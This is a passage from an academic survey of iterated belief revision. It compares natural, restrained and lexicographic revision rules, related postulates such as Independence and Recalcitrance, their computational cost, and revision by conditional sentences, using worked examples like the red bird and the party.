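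| Restrained | w < v, or w ≤ v and either A is true at w or A is false at v |
| Lexicographic | A is true at w and false at v, or A has the same truth value at both and w ≤ v |

All three rules satisfy C1 to C4. Natural revision makes the smallest change to the order that AGM and those postulates allow, and lexicographic revision makes the largest.

### The red bird

Suppose an agent believes that an animal is a bird, has no view about its colour, and would still have none if it learned that the animal was not a bird. The agent then learns that the animal is red.

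| World | Start | Natural | Restrained | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red bird | first | first | first | first |
| Non-red bird | first | second | second | third |
| Red non-bird | second | third | third | second |
| Non-red non-bird | second | third | fourth | fourth |

Suppose the agent then learns that the animal is not a bird. Under natural revision the two non-bird worlds are still equally plausible, so the agent no longer has a view about the colour. Under the other two rules the red non-bird world is more plausible, so the agent still believes the animal is red.

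Darwiche and Pearl's main objection to natural revision is that it can discard a belief we have no reason to give up. In their example, we meet a strange animal that appears to be a bird. It comes closer and we see clearly that it is red. To remove any doubt, we call in an expert, who says that it is not a bird. Natural revision then makes us stop believing that it is red, as if we had never seen its colour.

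A different last message separates restrained from lexicographic revision. If the agent learns that the animal is not both a bird and red, only the last three rows of the table remain possible. Under restrained revision, as under natural revision, the agent concludes that the animal is a non-red bird, giving up its newer belief. Under lexicographic revision it concludes that the animal is a red non-bird, giving up its older belief. In the numerical version of this example, accepting "red" with firmness 1 gives the same order as restrained revision, and firmness 3 gives the same order as lexicographic revision.

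The pattern is clearer over a longer sequence. Suppose an agent with no opinions learns in turn that an animal is a bird, that it is red, that it sings and that it nests nearby.

| Next message | Natural | Restrained | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is not a bird | loses the other three beliefs | keeps the other three | keeps the other three |
| It does not sing | keeps "bird" and "red", loses "nests nearby" | keeps the other three | keeps the other three |
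| One of the four is false | gives up "nests nearby" | gives up "nests nearby" | gives up "bird" |

When a belief proves false, an agent that follows natural revision also loses every belief it acquired later, while one that follows lexicographic or restrained revision loses only the false belief. If the agent must choose which belief to give up, lexicographic revision favours keeping the newest beliefs and restrained revision the oldest.

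### The case for natural revision

Boutilier argues that an agent should change its conditional beliefs as little as possible. Under the Ramsey test, the plausibility order determines those beliefs, so keeping them means keeping the order. AGM requires the most plausible A-worlds to move to the top, and natural revision changes nothing else. In the bird example, an agent that uses restrained or lexicographic revision acquires a new conditional belief, "if it is not a bird, it is red", which neither AGM nor C1 to C4 requires.

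One postulate characterises the rule. Given the AGM postulates for belief states, a revision rule is natural revision exactly when it satisfies

if ¬B ∈ Bel(Ψ∗A), then Bel((Ψ∗A)∗B) = Bel(Ψ∗B).

So if B contradicts what the agent believes after learning A, the agent responds to B as if it had never learned A. C2 requires this only when B contradicts A itself. In the red bird story, "not a bird" contradicts "it is a red bird" but not "it is red", so the postulate covers this case, which C2 leaves open.

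When B does not contradict the agent's beliefs after learning A, AGM already makes the two revisions equivalent to a single revision by A ∧ B. Natural revision therefore reduces any two revisions to one. Boutilier used this to reduce nested conditionals to simple ones. By the Ramsey test, the agent accepts A ⇒ (B ⇒ C) exactly when it would believe C after learning A and then B. To find out whether it does, we look only at flat conditionals:

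1. If the agent does not accept A ⇒ ¬B, it accepts A ⇒ (B ⇒ C) exactly when it accepts (A ∧ B) ⇒ C.
2. If it does accept A ⇒ ¬B, it accepts A ⇒ (B ⇒ C) exactly when it accepts B ⇒ C.

Repeating the procedure removes any further conditionals nested in the consequent. The agent in the bird example accepts "red ⇒ bird", so by step 2 it accepts "red ⇒ (¬bird ⇒ red)" only if it already accepts "¬bird ⇒ red". It does not, and this is the red bird objection restated as a nested conditional.

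The reduction is convenient, but it gives no reason to prefer natural revision, because lexicographic and restrained revision have one too. Under each rule, learning A and then B has the same effect on factual beliefs as learning A ∧ B in some cases and learning B alone in all others.

| Rule | Two revisions amount to one revision by A ∧ B when |
|---|---|
| Natural | the agent would not disbelieve B after learning A |
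| Restrained | it would not disbelieve B after learning A, or would not disbelieve A after learning B |
| Lexicographic | A and B are logically consistent |

Spohn's update has no such reduction. If the bird agent, with non-birds at rank 2, accepts "red" with firmness 2 and then learns "not both a bird and red", it is undecided between a non-red bird and a red non-bird. No single revision of its original order could produce this tie, because that order makes the non-red bird strictly more plausible than the red non-bird.

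Liberatore (2023) gives a better defence of natural revision in *Natural revision is contingently-conditionalized revision*. Natural revision makes the agent believe the new sentence only under current conditions, which Liberatore thinks is right in some cases and wrong in others. *Iterated belief revision: from postulates to abilities* (Liberatore, 2025) gives the example of a hunter who believes that a bird is red because a postman reported a red bird in a thicket. When the hunter finds no bird there, the hunter also gives up the belief about its colour.

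If the postman reported a red bird in the thicket in a single sentence, C2 requires the hunter to give up the whole report on learning that the animal is not a bird, under any of the three rules. Natural revision makes a difference only if the postman first said that the animal was a bird and then, when asked, added that it was red. If the first statement proves false, the hunter has reason to distrust both, and natural revision correctly has the hunter give up both. Darwiche and Pearl's observers saw the colour for themselves, so they should still believe that the animal is red, and natural revision gives the wrong answer. The order and the sentences are the same in both cases, so no rule that takes only an order and a sentence can be right in both.

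### Old information against new

Rejecting natural revision leaves a choice between the other two rules. Booth and Meyer argue against lexicographic revision with an example. In a wildlife park, we see a creature that is clearly red but too far away for us to tell whether it is a bird. A local expert says that, since it is red, it is a bird, and we believe this. The creature then comes closer and is clearly not a bird. We should keep believing that it is red and conclude that the expert was wrong. Under lexicographic revision, we keep the expert's claim, because it is more recent than our observation of the colour and is logically consistent with "not a bird", and so we conclude that the creature is not red.

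Restrained revision gives the right answer here, which follows from a general result that Booth and Meyer prove. If each message in a sequence is consistent on its own with the agent's initial beliefs, the agent still has all those beliefs at the end. At each step the message is true in some of the initially most plausible worlds, so only worlds from that initial group move to the top, and no world outside the group can overtake any world in it.

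An example of Darwiche and Pearl's counts against restrained revision. We believe that exactly one of John and Mary committed a murder. We then get persuasive evidence that John did it, followed by persuasive evidence that Mary did. Darwiche and Pearl think we should conclude that both were involved. Under restrained revision, we still believe that there was only one murderer, so we conclude that John is innocent. Booth and Meyer reply that this objection assumes that recent information takes precedence, which the wildlife park example shows is not always true. The reply is fair, but it means that restrained revision is wrong wherever the assumption holds.

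Another of Booth and Meyer's results creates a more serious difficulty for their rule. They prove that if an agent would disbelieve B after learning A, and also after learning ¬A, then under restrained revision

Bel(((Ψ∗A)∗¬A)∗B) = Bel((Ψ∗A)∗B).

They list this among the ways in which the rule preserves older information. In the bird example, an agent that hears "red", then "not red", then "not a bird" ends up believing that the animal is red. The first report puts the red non-bird ahead of the non-red one. The second report moves only the non-red bird to the top and leaves the order of the two non-birds unchanged, because they are no longer tied. So when the agent learns that the animal is not a bird, it goes back to the first report's colour, even though the second report corrected it.

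| Case | Natural | Restrained | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife park | red | red | not red |
| Murder | Mary only | Mary only | John and Mary |
| "Red", "not red", "not a bird" | no view on colour | red | not red |

Of the three rules, only lexicographic revision gives the intuitive answer in the last case, but it is also the only one that fails in the park example. Booth and Meyer do not claim that restrained revision is always right, and they call for a principled way to choose a rule for each context.

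### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Many other rules satisfy AGM and C1 to C4. For instance, an agent could use lexicographic revision when its order contains no ties and restrained revision otherwise. Chandler and Booth (2022), in *Elementary Belief Revision Operators*, ask why researchers keep returning to the same three. Their answer uses independence of irrelevant alternatives, a principle from social choice theory, which studies how to combine several people's preferences into one ranking. The principle requires the group's ranking of two options to depend only on how each member ranks those two.

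To apply this to revision, they treat worlds as the options and use two "voters": the agent's old order and the new sentence A, which ranks all A-worlds equally and above all ¬A-worlds. Under the principle, the new ranking of two worlds depends only on how the old order ranked them and on whether A is true at each. The most plausible A-worlds are an exception, because AGM puts them at the top whatever they were ranked against.

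Chandler and Booth prove that natural, restrained and lexicographic revision are the only rules that satisfy this principle together with AGM and C1 to C4. C1 and C2 fix the order of any two worlds where A has the same truth value, which leaves only pairs of an A-world and a ¬A-world. Together with the principle, they also imply that the agent must apply the same rule to all such pairs. If the A-world was ahead, C3 keeps it ahead. If the two were tied, C4 allows the A-world to stay level or move ahead. If the A-world was behind, it may stay behind, draw level or move ahead. That gives six combinations, three of which are natural, restrained and lexicographic revision.

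| Rule | An A-world that was tied | An A-world that was behind |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | stays tied | stays behind |
| Restrained | moves ahead | stays behind |
| Lexicographic | moves ahead | moves ahead |

The other three combinations lead to contradictions. Let u and v be ¬A-worlds with u ahead of v, let w be an A-world, and let some other A-world be at the top.

1. Suppose that ties remain, but that an A-world that was behind draws level or moves ahead. Let w start level with v, and so behind u. After the revision w is still level with v, and by C2 u is still ahead of v, so w must still be behind u. But the rule says that w is now level with u or ahead of it.
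2. Suppose instead that ties break in favour of A and an A-world that was behind draws level. Let w start behind both u and v. It is now level with both, although by C2 u is still ahead of v.

The theorem explains what the three rules have in common, but it supports them only as far as the principle is plausible. Ranking functions make clear why the principle is doubtful. Whether a report of "red" should lift the red non-bird above the non-red bird seems to depend on how far apart they were, but the principle allows only their order to count. Chandler and Booth have a related worry, that the principle implies a belief state is nothing more than a plausibility order. They trace this implication to the part of the principle that concerns the old order, and they suggest looking for a weaker version of that part.

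Only lexicographic revision satisfies the stronger principle that drops the exception for the most plausible A-worlds. Chandler and Booth derive this from Arrow's theorem, which implies that the ranking must have a "dictator", a voter whose strict preferences always prevail. The dictator cannot be the old order, because the agent would then fail to believe some of the sentences it learns, so it must be the new sentence, which makes the revision lexicographic.

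Work on contraction has not settled the choice either. In 2019 Chandler and Booth considered two conditions that extend Levi's method, which builds a revision out of a contraction, to sequences of changes. They concluded that only natural revision satisfies both, but withdrew this conclusion in 2022 because restrained revision does too.

### Which orders an agent can reach

Liberatore (2025) studies which orders an agent can reach from a given starting point by some sequence of revisions, rather than which conditions a rule satisfies. The answers are the same for all three rules.

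Under natural, lexicographic or restrained revision, an agent that starts with all worlds tied can reach any order of them. It first learns a sentence true at exactly the worlds meant for the bottom level, then one for the level above, and so on up to the top. The worlds where each new sentence is true are still tied with one another when the agent learns it, so they are all equally plausible and move to the top together. The three rules differ only in how they treat less plausible worlds where the sentence is true, and here there are none.

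The same method can reverse any order. Suppose an agent ranks "red bird" first, "non-red bird" second and the two kinds of non-bird last. If it learns "it is a red bird", then "it is a non-red bird", then "it is not a bird", it ends with the non-birds first, the non-red bird second and the red bird last.

However, an agent that follows any of these rules can never make two worlds equally plausible once it has ranked one above the other. The rules split levels but never merge them, so each level of the new order contains worlds from only one level of the old order. If two worlds are tied at the end of a sequence of revisions, they were therefore tied at every earlier step, including the start.

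This also limits what the agent can believe. If an agent believes only that an animal is a bird, and then hears that the animal is red, it ranks the red bird above the non-red bird from then on, or the reverse if later news changes its mind. No further revision can bring back its original belief set, in which the animal is a bird of unknown colour, even if the colour report proves worthless. Spohn had raised the same complaint about two of the rules, and his ranking functions avoid the problem.

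Other revision rules, such as full meet revision, can create ties, though full meet revision never produces orders with more than two levels. An agent that may use both full meet and lexicographic revision can reach every order except the one in which all worlds are tied.

Liberatore proves that a rule cannot reach this last, flat order from any other order if it obeys Success and changes nothing when the agent learns a tautology. If all worlds are tied after revision by A, then by Success A is true at all of them, so A is a tautology and the order was already flat. Part of the limitation therefore comes from revision itself, since every revision adds a belief, but the inability to make two particular worlds equal does not. That inability matters for someone who thinks they are more likely to see a lunar eclipse than a solar one, and then takes a job that will bring them to cities where both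 will occur.

### Computational cost

A language with 30 atomic sentences has more than a billion possible worlds, so a program usually cannot store a plausibility order as a list. It can instead store the sequence of sentences learned and work out the order when needed. *On Mixed Iterated Revisions* (2021) shows that deciding whether an agent believes a given sentence after such a sequence is equally hard for all three rules. The problem is Δ₂ᵖ-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a program could solve in polynomial time if it could call on a perfect solver for NP problems. The rules differ in how hard it is to compare two worlds. Under lexicographic revision, starting from no opinions, a program goes back from the latest sentence until it finds one that is true at only one of the two worlds, and that world is the more plausible. This takes polynomial time. For natural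 and restrained revision, *Forgetting in short and heterogeneous sequences of belief revisions* (2025) shows that the same comparison is Dᵖ-hard, and so at least as hard as any NP problem. Intuitively, this is because the program must know which worlds were the most plausible at each step. *Can we forget how we learned?* (Liberatore 2024) points out that a sequence of lexicographic revisions is also the most compact of the common ways to represent a belief state. Shortening the sequence further is difficult, since deciding whether its first revision makes any difference to the final order is coNP-complete even when there are only two revisions.

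## Stronger postulates and richer belief states

Natural revision satisfies C1 to C4, even though it can make an agent forget the colour of a red bird for no good reason. Jin and Thielscher trace this fault to all four postulates, which forbid the agent from losing some conditional beliefs and from gaining others but never require it to gain any. Someone who sees that an animal is red should gain the conditional belief that it is red even if it is not a bird.

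### When a new belief depends on an old one

To describe the fault exactly, Jin and Thielscher borrow a definition from Fariñas del Cerro and Herzig. A sentence B depends on a sentence A in a belief state Ψ when

B ∈ Bel(Ψ) and B ∉ Bel(Ψ∗¬A).

That is, the agent believes B but would give it up on learning that A is false. In the red bird story, an observer who follows natural revision believes the animal is red after seeing it clearly, but would give up that belief on learning that it is not a bird. So "red" depends on "bird", although the observer never thought that colour was related to being a bird.

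C2 prevents the opposite fault, in which an old belief comes to depend on the new one. If the observer would still believe "bird" after learning "not red", then by C2 it will still believe "bird" after learning "red" and then "not red". The matching protection for a new belief A is just C3 with ¬B in place of B. It guarantees that the agent will believe A after learning A and then ¬B, but only if the agent would have believed A on learning ¬B alone. An observer with no view about the colour would not have believed "red" on learning "not a bird", so C3 does not protect that belief.

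### Independence

Jin and Thielscher therefore weaken the condition in C3, and Booth and Meyer separately arrived at the same postulate. Independence says that

if ¬A ∉ Bel(Ψ∗B), then A ∈ Bel((Ψ∗A)∗B).

An agent that learns A and then B still believes A, unless learning B alone would have made it disbelieve A. An observer who sees that an animal is red and then learns that it is not a bird still believes it is red, because learning only that it is not a bird would not have made the observer think it was another colour.

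A revision rule that obeys the AGM postulates satisfies Independence if and only if, whenever the agent learns A, any A-world that was at least as plausible as a given ¬A-world becomes strictly more plausible than it.

Suppose first that the order condition holds, and that B alone would not make the agent disbelieve A.

1. At least one of the most plausible B-worlds is then an A-world. Call it w.
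2. w is at least as plausible as every B-world where A is false.
3. After the agent learns A, w is strictly more plausible than all of those worlds.
4. None of them can then be among the most plausible B-worlds, so the agent believes A after learning B.

Suppose instead that Independence holds. Let w be an A-world that is at least as plausible as a ¬A-world v, and let B be true only at w and v. An agent who learned only B would still consider w possible, so it would not disbelieve A. By Independence, an agent who learns A and then B believes A, so it considers only w possible. Therefore, w must be strictly more plausible than v after the agent learns A.

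Independence implies both C3 and C4. Let B be consistent. If the agent would believe A after learning B alone, it would not disbelieve A, so by Independence it believes A after learning A and then B, as C3 requires. If the agent would not disbelieve A after learning B alone, then by Independence it believes A after learning A and then B, and so does not disbelieve it, as C4 requires.

Independence also gives repetition some effect. When a friend repeats that the lady is smart, C4 only prevents "smart, not rich" from becoming less plausible than "not smart, rich". If the two were equally plausible, Independence makes "smart, not rich" more plausible, so when we then learn that she lacks one of the two qualities, we conclude that she is smart but not rich.

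Natural revision leaves such ties in place, so Independence excludes it. Restrained and lexicographic revision both break them, so Independence allows both. Booth and Meyer call a rule admissible if it satisfies the AGM postulates, C1, C2 and Independence, and gives the same order for logically equivalent inputs. Among admissible rules, restrained revision changes the order least and lexicographic revision changes it most. Jin and Thielscher prove that reinforcement revision also satisfies Independence, even when the strength of the evidence varies from one revision to the next.

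Excluding natural revision has a drawback. The hunter who relied on the postman's two reports had good reason to give up the belief about the colour along with the belief about the bird, but Independence requires the hunter to keep the belief about the colour. A defender can reply, as defenders of C2 do, that the hunter should revise by "the postman says it is red".

Together with C1, Independence settles the outcome of most pairs of revisions. If B alone would not make the agent disbelieve A, then

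Bel((Ψ∗A)∗B) = Bel(Ψ∗(A ∧ B)).

This follows by the argument that derives a similar result from C1 and C3, but here Independence guarantees that the agent still believes A at the end. AGM already gives the same result when A alone would not make the agent disbelieve B. The only open cases are those where each sentence by itself would make the agent disbelieve the other. Booth and Meyer say the two sentences then "counteract".

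### Recalcitrance

Nayak and colleagues had earlier proposed a stronger postulate, Recalcitrance, which settles these cases too:

if A and B are logically consistent with each other, then A ∈ Bel((Ψ∗A)∗B).

This requires every A-world to overtake every ¬A-world, so among rules that satisfy AGM, C1 and C2, only lexicographic revision meets it.

Jin and Thielscher argue that Recalcitrance gives new information too much weight. Alice's parents taught her that someone who has told a lie is not a good person, so she believes that if Bob has lied, he is not good. After a first date she comes to believe that he is good. A reliable friend then tells her that he has lied, and she believes it. "Bob is good" and "Bob has lied" are logically consistent, so Recalcitrance requires Alice to go on thinking Bob good and to reject what her parents taught her. It seems at least as reasonable for her to change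 her mind about Bob. Independence allows this, because the news that he had lied would, by itself, have made her think he was not good. Booth and Meyer attribute the problem to the condition in Recalcitrance, which depends only on the logical relation between the two sentences and not on what the agent believed before.

Nayak and colleagues defend Recalcitrance with an example. An agent believes that Tweety is a bird and that Tweety sings, and would keep either belief if it gave up the other. It hears that Tweety is not a bird, and then that Tweety does not sing. They hold that it must now believe both reports, as Recalcitrance requires. Jin and Thielscher reply that the agent may have been sure from the start that if Tweety doesn't sing, it is a bird. Such an agent could reasonably conclude from the second report that the first was wrong.

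Each answer suits a different agent, but the plausibility order does not always show which agent is which.

### Is a belief state just an order of worlds?

Natural, restrained and lexicographic revision all treat a belief state as a plausibility order. Booth and Chandler, in *The Irreducibility of Iterated to Single Revision*, state the assumption behind this as the principle that if two agents would form the same beliefs on learning any one sentence, they would also form the same beliefs on learning any two in turn. If the principle holds, such agents would also agree after any longer sequence, because once both have learned the same first sentence, they would respond alike to any single sentence after it, and the principle applies to them again. The plausibility order would then determine an agent's beliefs after any sequence of revisions.

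Under a stronger principle, which all three rules also satisfy, two agents who would respond alike to each sentence built only from A and B must also respond alike to A followed by B. Booth and Chandler give a counterexample. Sam and Pam are invited to a party too far out of town to be worth the trip, so you believe that neither will go. If you learned that Sam was going, you would still expect Pam to stay at home, and vice versa, because the party would still be too far away. If you learned only that at least one was going, you would have no idea which.

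| Who goes | Place in the order |
|---|---|
| Neither | first |
| Pam only | second |
| Sam only | second |
| Both | third |

You now learn that Pam is going, and then that Sam is. If you think they have never met, you should conclude that both are going. If you are convinced that they dislike each other and avoid going to the same parties, you may reasonably conclude that Pam isn't going after all. The table fits both cases, but each of the three rules gives the same answer in both. Lexicographic revision makes you believe that both are going, and the other two rules make you believe that only Sam is.

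Ranking functions can tell the cases apart, even though the initial order is the same in all of them. Suppose "neither" has rank 0, each of the middle rows has rank 1, and "both" has some higher rank k. Reinforcement revision by "Pam is going" with strength 1 then moves "Sam only" to rank 2 and "both" to k − 1. When you next learn that Sam is going, you conclude that Pam is going too if k is 2, have no view about her if k is 3, and conclude that she is not going if k is 4 or more.

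Booth and Chandler explain the difference by what each version of you counts as evidence. If you think that Sam and Pam dislike each other, Sam's going is evidence that Pam will not. Their example refutes the stronger principle, but a defender of orders can reply that the weaker one survives. The two versions of you have different beliefs about whether Sam and Pam dislike each other, so their full orders differ once the language has a sentence for this. Booth and Chandler then imagine an agent whose language contains only "Pam is going", "Sam is going" and their combinations, and hold that such an agent could still reasonably take either attitude. They concede that the principle might hold for agents with a larger vocabulary, but find it unappealing that a belief state should be an order for some agents and something richer for others.

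They offer another pair of cases. In both, you believe that the party has been cancelled. Learning that Pam was going would lead you to conclude that it was on, but leave you with no view about Sam, and vice versa. You then learn that Pam is going, and later that Sam is. If they have never met, you believe that both are going. If their friendship is volatile, you may suspend judgment about Pam. This last response is natural, but it contradicts AGM itself. Learning about Pam left it open whether Sam was going, so Preservation requires you to keep your belief about Pam when you learn about Sam. The case is therefore an objection to Preservation rather than to the idea that an AGM agent's state is an order, much like the case of the oak and the termites.

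### Proper ordinal intervals

Booth and Chandler (2018), in *On Strengthening the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, keep Independence and add structure to the order. They give each world w two positions on a single scale, where a lower position means more plausible. If the new sentence is true at w, the agent uses the first position, w⁺. If it is false at w, the agent uses the second, w⁻. The positions must meet two conditions:

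- w⁺ < w⁻ for every world w.
- w⁺ ≤ v⁺ exactly when w⁻ ≤ v⁻, for all worlds w and v.

The first positions give the agent's plausibility order. Each world thus has an interval, and the assignment is called a proper ordinal interval assignment, "ordinal" because only the sequence of the positions matters and not the distances between them. To revise by A, the agent takes two steps:

1. Rank every A-world by its first position and every other world by its second.
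2. Move the most plausible A-worlds to the top and leave the rest as they are.

These intervals distinguish the two versions of the party:

| Who goes | If they have never met | If they dislike each other |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 and 2 | 0 and 2 |
| Pam only | 1 and 3 | 1 and 3 |
| Sam only | 1 and 3 | 1 and 3 |
| Both | 2 and 4 | 4 and 5 |

When you learn that Pam is going, "Sam only" takes its second position, which is 3 in both columns. "Both" takes its first position, which is 2 in the middle column and 4 in the last. So when you then learn that Sam is going, you believe that both are going if you started with the middle column, and that only Sam is going if you started with the last. Step 2 guarantees Success. If you think they dislike each other and you learn that both are going, step 1 puts "both" at 4 and "neither" at 2, so without step 2 you would still believe that neither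 was going.

Lexicographic revision is the special case where every first position comes before every second position. Restrained revision is the case where the intervals of worlds on different levels never overlap. All interval rules are admissible, but not every admissible rule is an interval rule, because intervals also connect the agent's responses to different first messages. The simplest connection of this kind would be

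if A ∉ Bel((Ψ∗A)∗B), then A ∉ Bel((Ψ∗C)∗B), for any C.

Under this principle, if learning some sentence first would lead the agent to believe A after learning B, then learning A first would too. Booth and Chandler show that, given AGM, the principle implies Recalcitrance. Suppose that A and B are consistent with each other. An agent that learns A ∧ B believes both, so it still believes A after then learning B. By the principle, it must also believe A after learning A and then B.

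The principle is also wrong in ordinary cases. If you hear that a woman is a professional archer and then that she missed a target at five yards, you may stop believing that she is a professional. If you first hear that she is a professional archer who isn't wearing her glasses, and then that she missed, you may keep believing it. Interval rules satisfy a weaker version of the principle, which applies only if the agent, after learning C, believes that A and B are not both true. Someone who has heard about the glasses leaves open that a professional could have missed, so the weaker version does not apply.

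Intervals also let an agent suspend judgment. Under lexicographic and restrained revision, an agent that learns A and then B always ends up believing or disbelieving A. But if B is "The Oracle says that A might be false", the agent may reasonably have no view about A. An interval rule allows this when a first position equals a second position, as it would if "both" had 3 as its first position in the table.

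The intervals determine the agent's next plausibility order but not its next intervals, so they do not settle what the agent believes after a third message. AGM has the same kind of gap after a second message, while ranking functions have no such gap.

### States that record what the agent has learned

A belief state could instead be the list of sentences the agent has learned. The agent revises by adding the new sentence to the end of the list, and the theory then needs a rule for deriving a belief set from the list.

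Daniel Lehmann proposed a theory of this kind in 1995, after his work with Freund on C2. As Jin and Thielscher describe it, the agent has a fixed series of sets of worlds, each containing the one before, and starts at the smallest. When news contradicts its beliefs, it moves outward to the first set that contains a world where the news is true, and believes whatever holds in all the worlds of that set where the news is true. It never moves back. Suppose the smallest set contains only the red bird and the next contains all four animals. The agent starts by believing that the animal is a red bird. If it hears "not a bird" and then "a bird", it ends up with no view about the colour, whereas under C2 it would believe "red" again.

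Konieczny and Pino Pérez's revision with memory gives each sentence its own plausibility order, with the worlds where the sentence is true tied at the top. To compare two worlds, the agent first uses the order for the latest sentence and, if they rank equally there, goes back to the sentence before, and so on. This solves the circuit problem. If the order for "the adder and the multiplier are working" puts the worlds where one of them works above the world where neither does, an agent that then learns that the adder is not working will still believe that the multiplier works. If every sentence's order has just two levels, the result is lexicographic revision.

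Revision with memory satisfies Recalcitrance, so it cannot give the answer that fits the case of people who dislike each other. Keeping the list of sentences also adds little, because the new order depends only on the old order and the latest sentence. Two agents with different histories but the same order will therefore respond in the same way to everything they learn from then on.

Rott objects that the series of sets underlying Lehmann's theory is external to the agent's beliefs and never changes, whatever the agent learns. Jin and Thielscher extend the objection to revision with memory, because the order attached to each sentence is also fixed in advance. Konieczny and Pino Pérez later allowed the same sentence to come with different orders on different occasions. This meets the objection, but in Jin and Thielscher's view the agent is then revising one belief state by another, which is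 a different operation from revising by a sentence.

Schwind, Konieczny and Pino Pérez, in *On the Representation of Darwiche and Pearl's Epistemic States for Iterated Belief Revision*, prove that plausibility orders cannot represent all of Darwiche and Pearl's belief states, and that some revision rules need uncountably many states. In a finite language, there are only countably many finite lists of sentences and countably many ranking functions with finite ranks, so neither can represent every rule that the postulates allow.

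### Postulates for longer sequences

C1 to C4 constrain each revision in relation to the next one, so an agent can satisfy them while repeatedly changing its method. Schwind, Konieczny and Pino Pérez (2023), in *Iteration of Iterated Belief Revision*, construct an example by tossing a coin for each possible belief set. The result determines whether the agent uses natural or lexicographic revision whenever it has that belief set. Each step satisfies C1 to C4, so the whole rule does too, although the agent has no reason to switch methods. Independence would exclude this rule but not a similar mixture of restrained and lexicographic revision.

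Their remedy is to state the postulates again with another sentence, X, between A and B:

| | Postulate |
|---|---|
| CE1 | If B ⊢ A, then Bel(((Ψ∗A)∗X)∗B) = Bel((Ψ∗X)∗B). |
| CE2 | If B ⊢ ¬A, then Bel(((Ψ∗A)∗X)∗B) = Bel((Ψ∗X)∗B). |
| CE3 | If A ∈ Bel((Ψ∗X)∗B), then A ∈ Bel(((Ψ∗A)∗X)∗B). |
| CE4 | If ¬A ∉ Bel((Ψ∗X)∗B), then ¬A ∉ Bel(((Ψ∗A)∗X)∗B). |
| CE5 | If X ∧ B ≡ Y ∧ B, and X alone and Y alone would each make the agent disbelieve B, then Bel((Ψ∗X)∗B) = Bel((Ψ∗Y)∗B). |

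If learning a tautology changes nothing, CE1 to CE4 imply C1 to C4, since X can be a tautology. CE5 requires a world to gain the same amount of plausibility whichever sentence promotes it, unless it is among the most plausible worlds where that sentence is true. The coin-tossing agent breaks these postulates because learning A can change its belief set, and therefore the method it applies to X.

The new postulates also exclude rules that nobody would call erratic. Suppose an agent that follows restrained revision has this order:

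| World | Start | After "red" | After "bird", then "red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-red bird | first | second | second |
| Non-red non-bird | second | third | third |
| Red bird | third | first | first |
| Red non-bird | third | first | fourth |

If the agent now learns that the animal is not a bird, its beliefs about the animal's colour depend on what it heard earlier. It believes that the animal is red if it heard only "red", but that the animal is not red if it heard "bird" before "red", even though it already believed the animal was a bird. CE2 forbids this difference. Natural revision violates CE1. Lexicographic revision satisfies all five postulates, because the new order of two worlds depends only on their old order and on whether the new sentence is true at each.

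Schwind and colleagues call it surprising that very few rules defined on plausibility orders satisfy their postulates. Anyone who accepts these postulates and treats a belief state as an order is therefore led towards the rule that Alice's case counts against. Adding ranks does not solve this, because reinforcement revision violates CE1 even when every report has the same strength. Under reinforcement revision, how far the X-worlds move depends on how firmly the agent disbelieved X, which learning A may have changed. This dependence seems reasonable, so there is reason to doubt that every agent must satisfy CE1.

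### Should the postulates fix a single answer?

Some researchers want the theory to determine a single result for each revision. Meng, Long and colleagues (2025), in *On Definite Iterated Belief Revision with Belief Algebras*, call existing postulates "too loose" because many different revision rules satisfy them. They give the example of several agents managing a city's traffic together. The agents start with the same beliefs and receive the same news, but if they revise differently, their plans may conflict.

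Meng and colleagues represent both the belief state and the new evidence by a belief algebra, which ranks sets of worlds instead of single worlds. Learning A, for instance, means preferring the set of A-worlds to the set of ¬A-worlds. This does not imply that each A-world is more plausible than each ¬A-world, so an algebra can express preferences that an order of worlds cannot. They then add postulates, including an upper limit on what the result of a revision may contain, and prove that exactly one result satisfies them for any state and evidence.

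Agents that need to stay coordinated could also agree to use the same existing rule. A theorem that guarantees a unique answer is a stronger reason to adopt a rule only if its postulates are convincing for every agent. A rule with a single output can give the right answer in both versions of the party example only if the belief state or the evidence records what the agent thinks of Sam and Pam.

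## Revising by a conditional sentence

In every revision so far, the agent has learned a factual sentence. People also learn conditionals. For example, a host might explain that if the bathroom light is on, the switch in the next room is up. In *Revision by Conditional Beliefs* (1993), Boutilier and Goldszmidt called it an open problem how an agent should change its conditional beliefs on learning such a rule. In 2020, Chandler and Booth still found only a few proposals.

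AGM gives no answer because its postulates cover only factual inputs. The representation theorem tells an agent to move to the most plausible worlds where the new sentence is true. However, no single world can settle whether an agent accepts a conditional, as Kern-Isberner, in *Conditional indifference and conditional preservation*, points out, because acceptance depends on a comparison between worlds. To learn A ⇒ B is therefore to change the plausibility order so that

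B is true in all the most plausible A-worlds.

For conditionals, this is the counterpart of Success. Some order satisfies it whenever A and B are consistent with each other. The conditional changes the belief state without becoming a member of the belief set, so Gärdenfors's theorem does not apply.

### Why the material conditional is not enough

The obvious substitute is to revise by A ⊃ B, which is a factual sentence. Chandler and Booth test this with an example in which two small children, Akira and Bashir, slept in a room with a bunk bed. Both beds are unmade in the morning, so a parent believes that the children slept in different beds, but has no view about who had the top one. If it turned out that they had shared a bed, the parent would have no view about which one. The parent then learns that if Akira slept on top, so did Bashir, because Bashir dislikes having anyone above him.

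| Akira | Bashir | Start | Natural revision by A ⊃ B | Chandler and Booth's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | Top | first | first | first |
| Top | Bottom | first | second | third |
| Top | Top | second | third | second |
| Bottom | Bottom | second | third | second |

A is "Akira slept on top" and B is "Bashir slept on top". Natural revision by A ⊃ B gives the parent the right factual belief, that Akira was on the bottom and Bashir on top. But the most plausible world with Akira on top is still the one with Bashir on the bottom. If the parent then learned that Akira slept on top, they would conclude that Bashir slept on the bottom, contrary to the conditional. Restrained revision gives the same order, so it fails too. Lexicographic revision succeeds because it ranks the world with Akira on top and Bashir on the bottom last.

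Among rules that satisfy AGM, C1 and C2 and give equivalent sentences the same effect, only lexicographic revision guarantees that revising by a material conditional always produces the corresponding ⇒ belief. To prove this, Chandler and Booth assume that a rule has this property and derive Recalcitrance, which only lexicographic revision satisfies among these rules. Let A and B be consistent with each other, and write C for A ⊃ B.

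1. A is logically equivalent to C ⊃ A. If A is true, so is C ⊃ A. If A is false, C is true, so C ⊃ A is false.
2. Learning A therefore has the same effect as learning C ⊃ A, which by assumption secures C ⇒ A.
3. So an agent that has learned A would still believe A after learning C.
4. C is true at every ¬A-world, and at those A-worlds where B is true. So, once the agent has learned A, some world where A and B are both true is more plausible than every ¬A-world.
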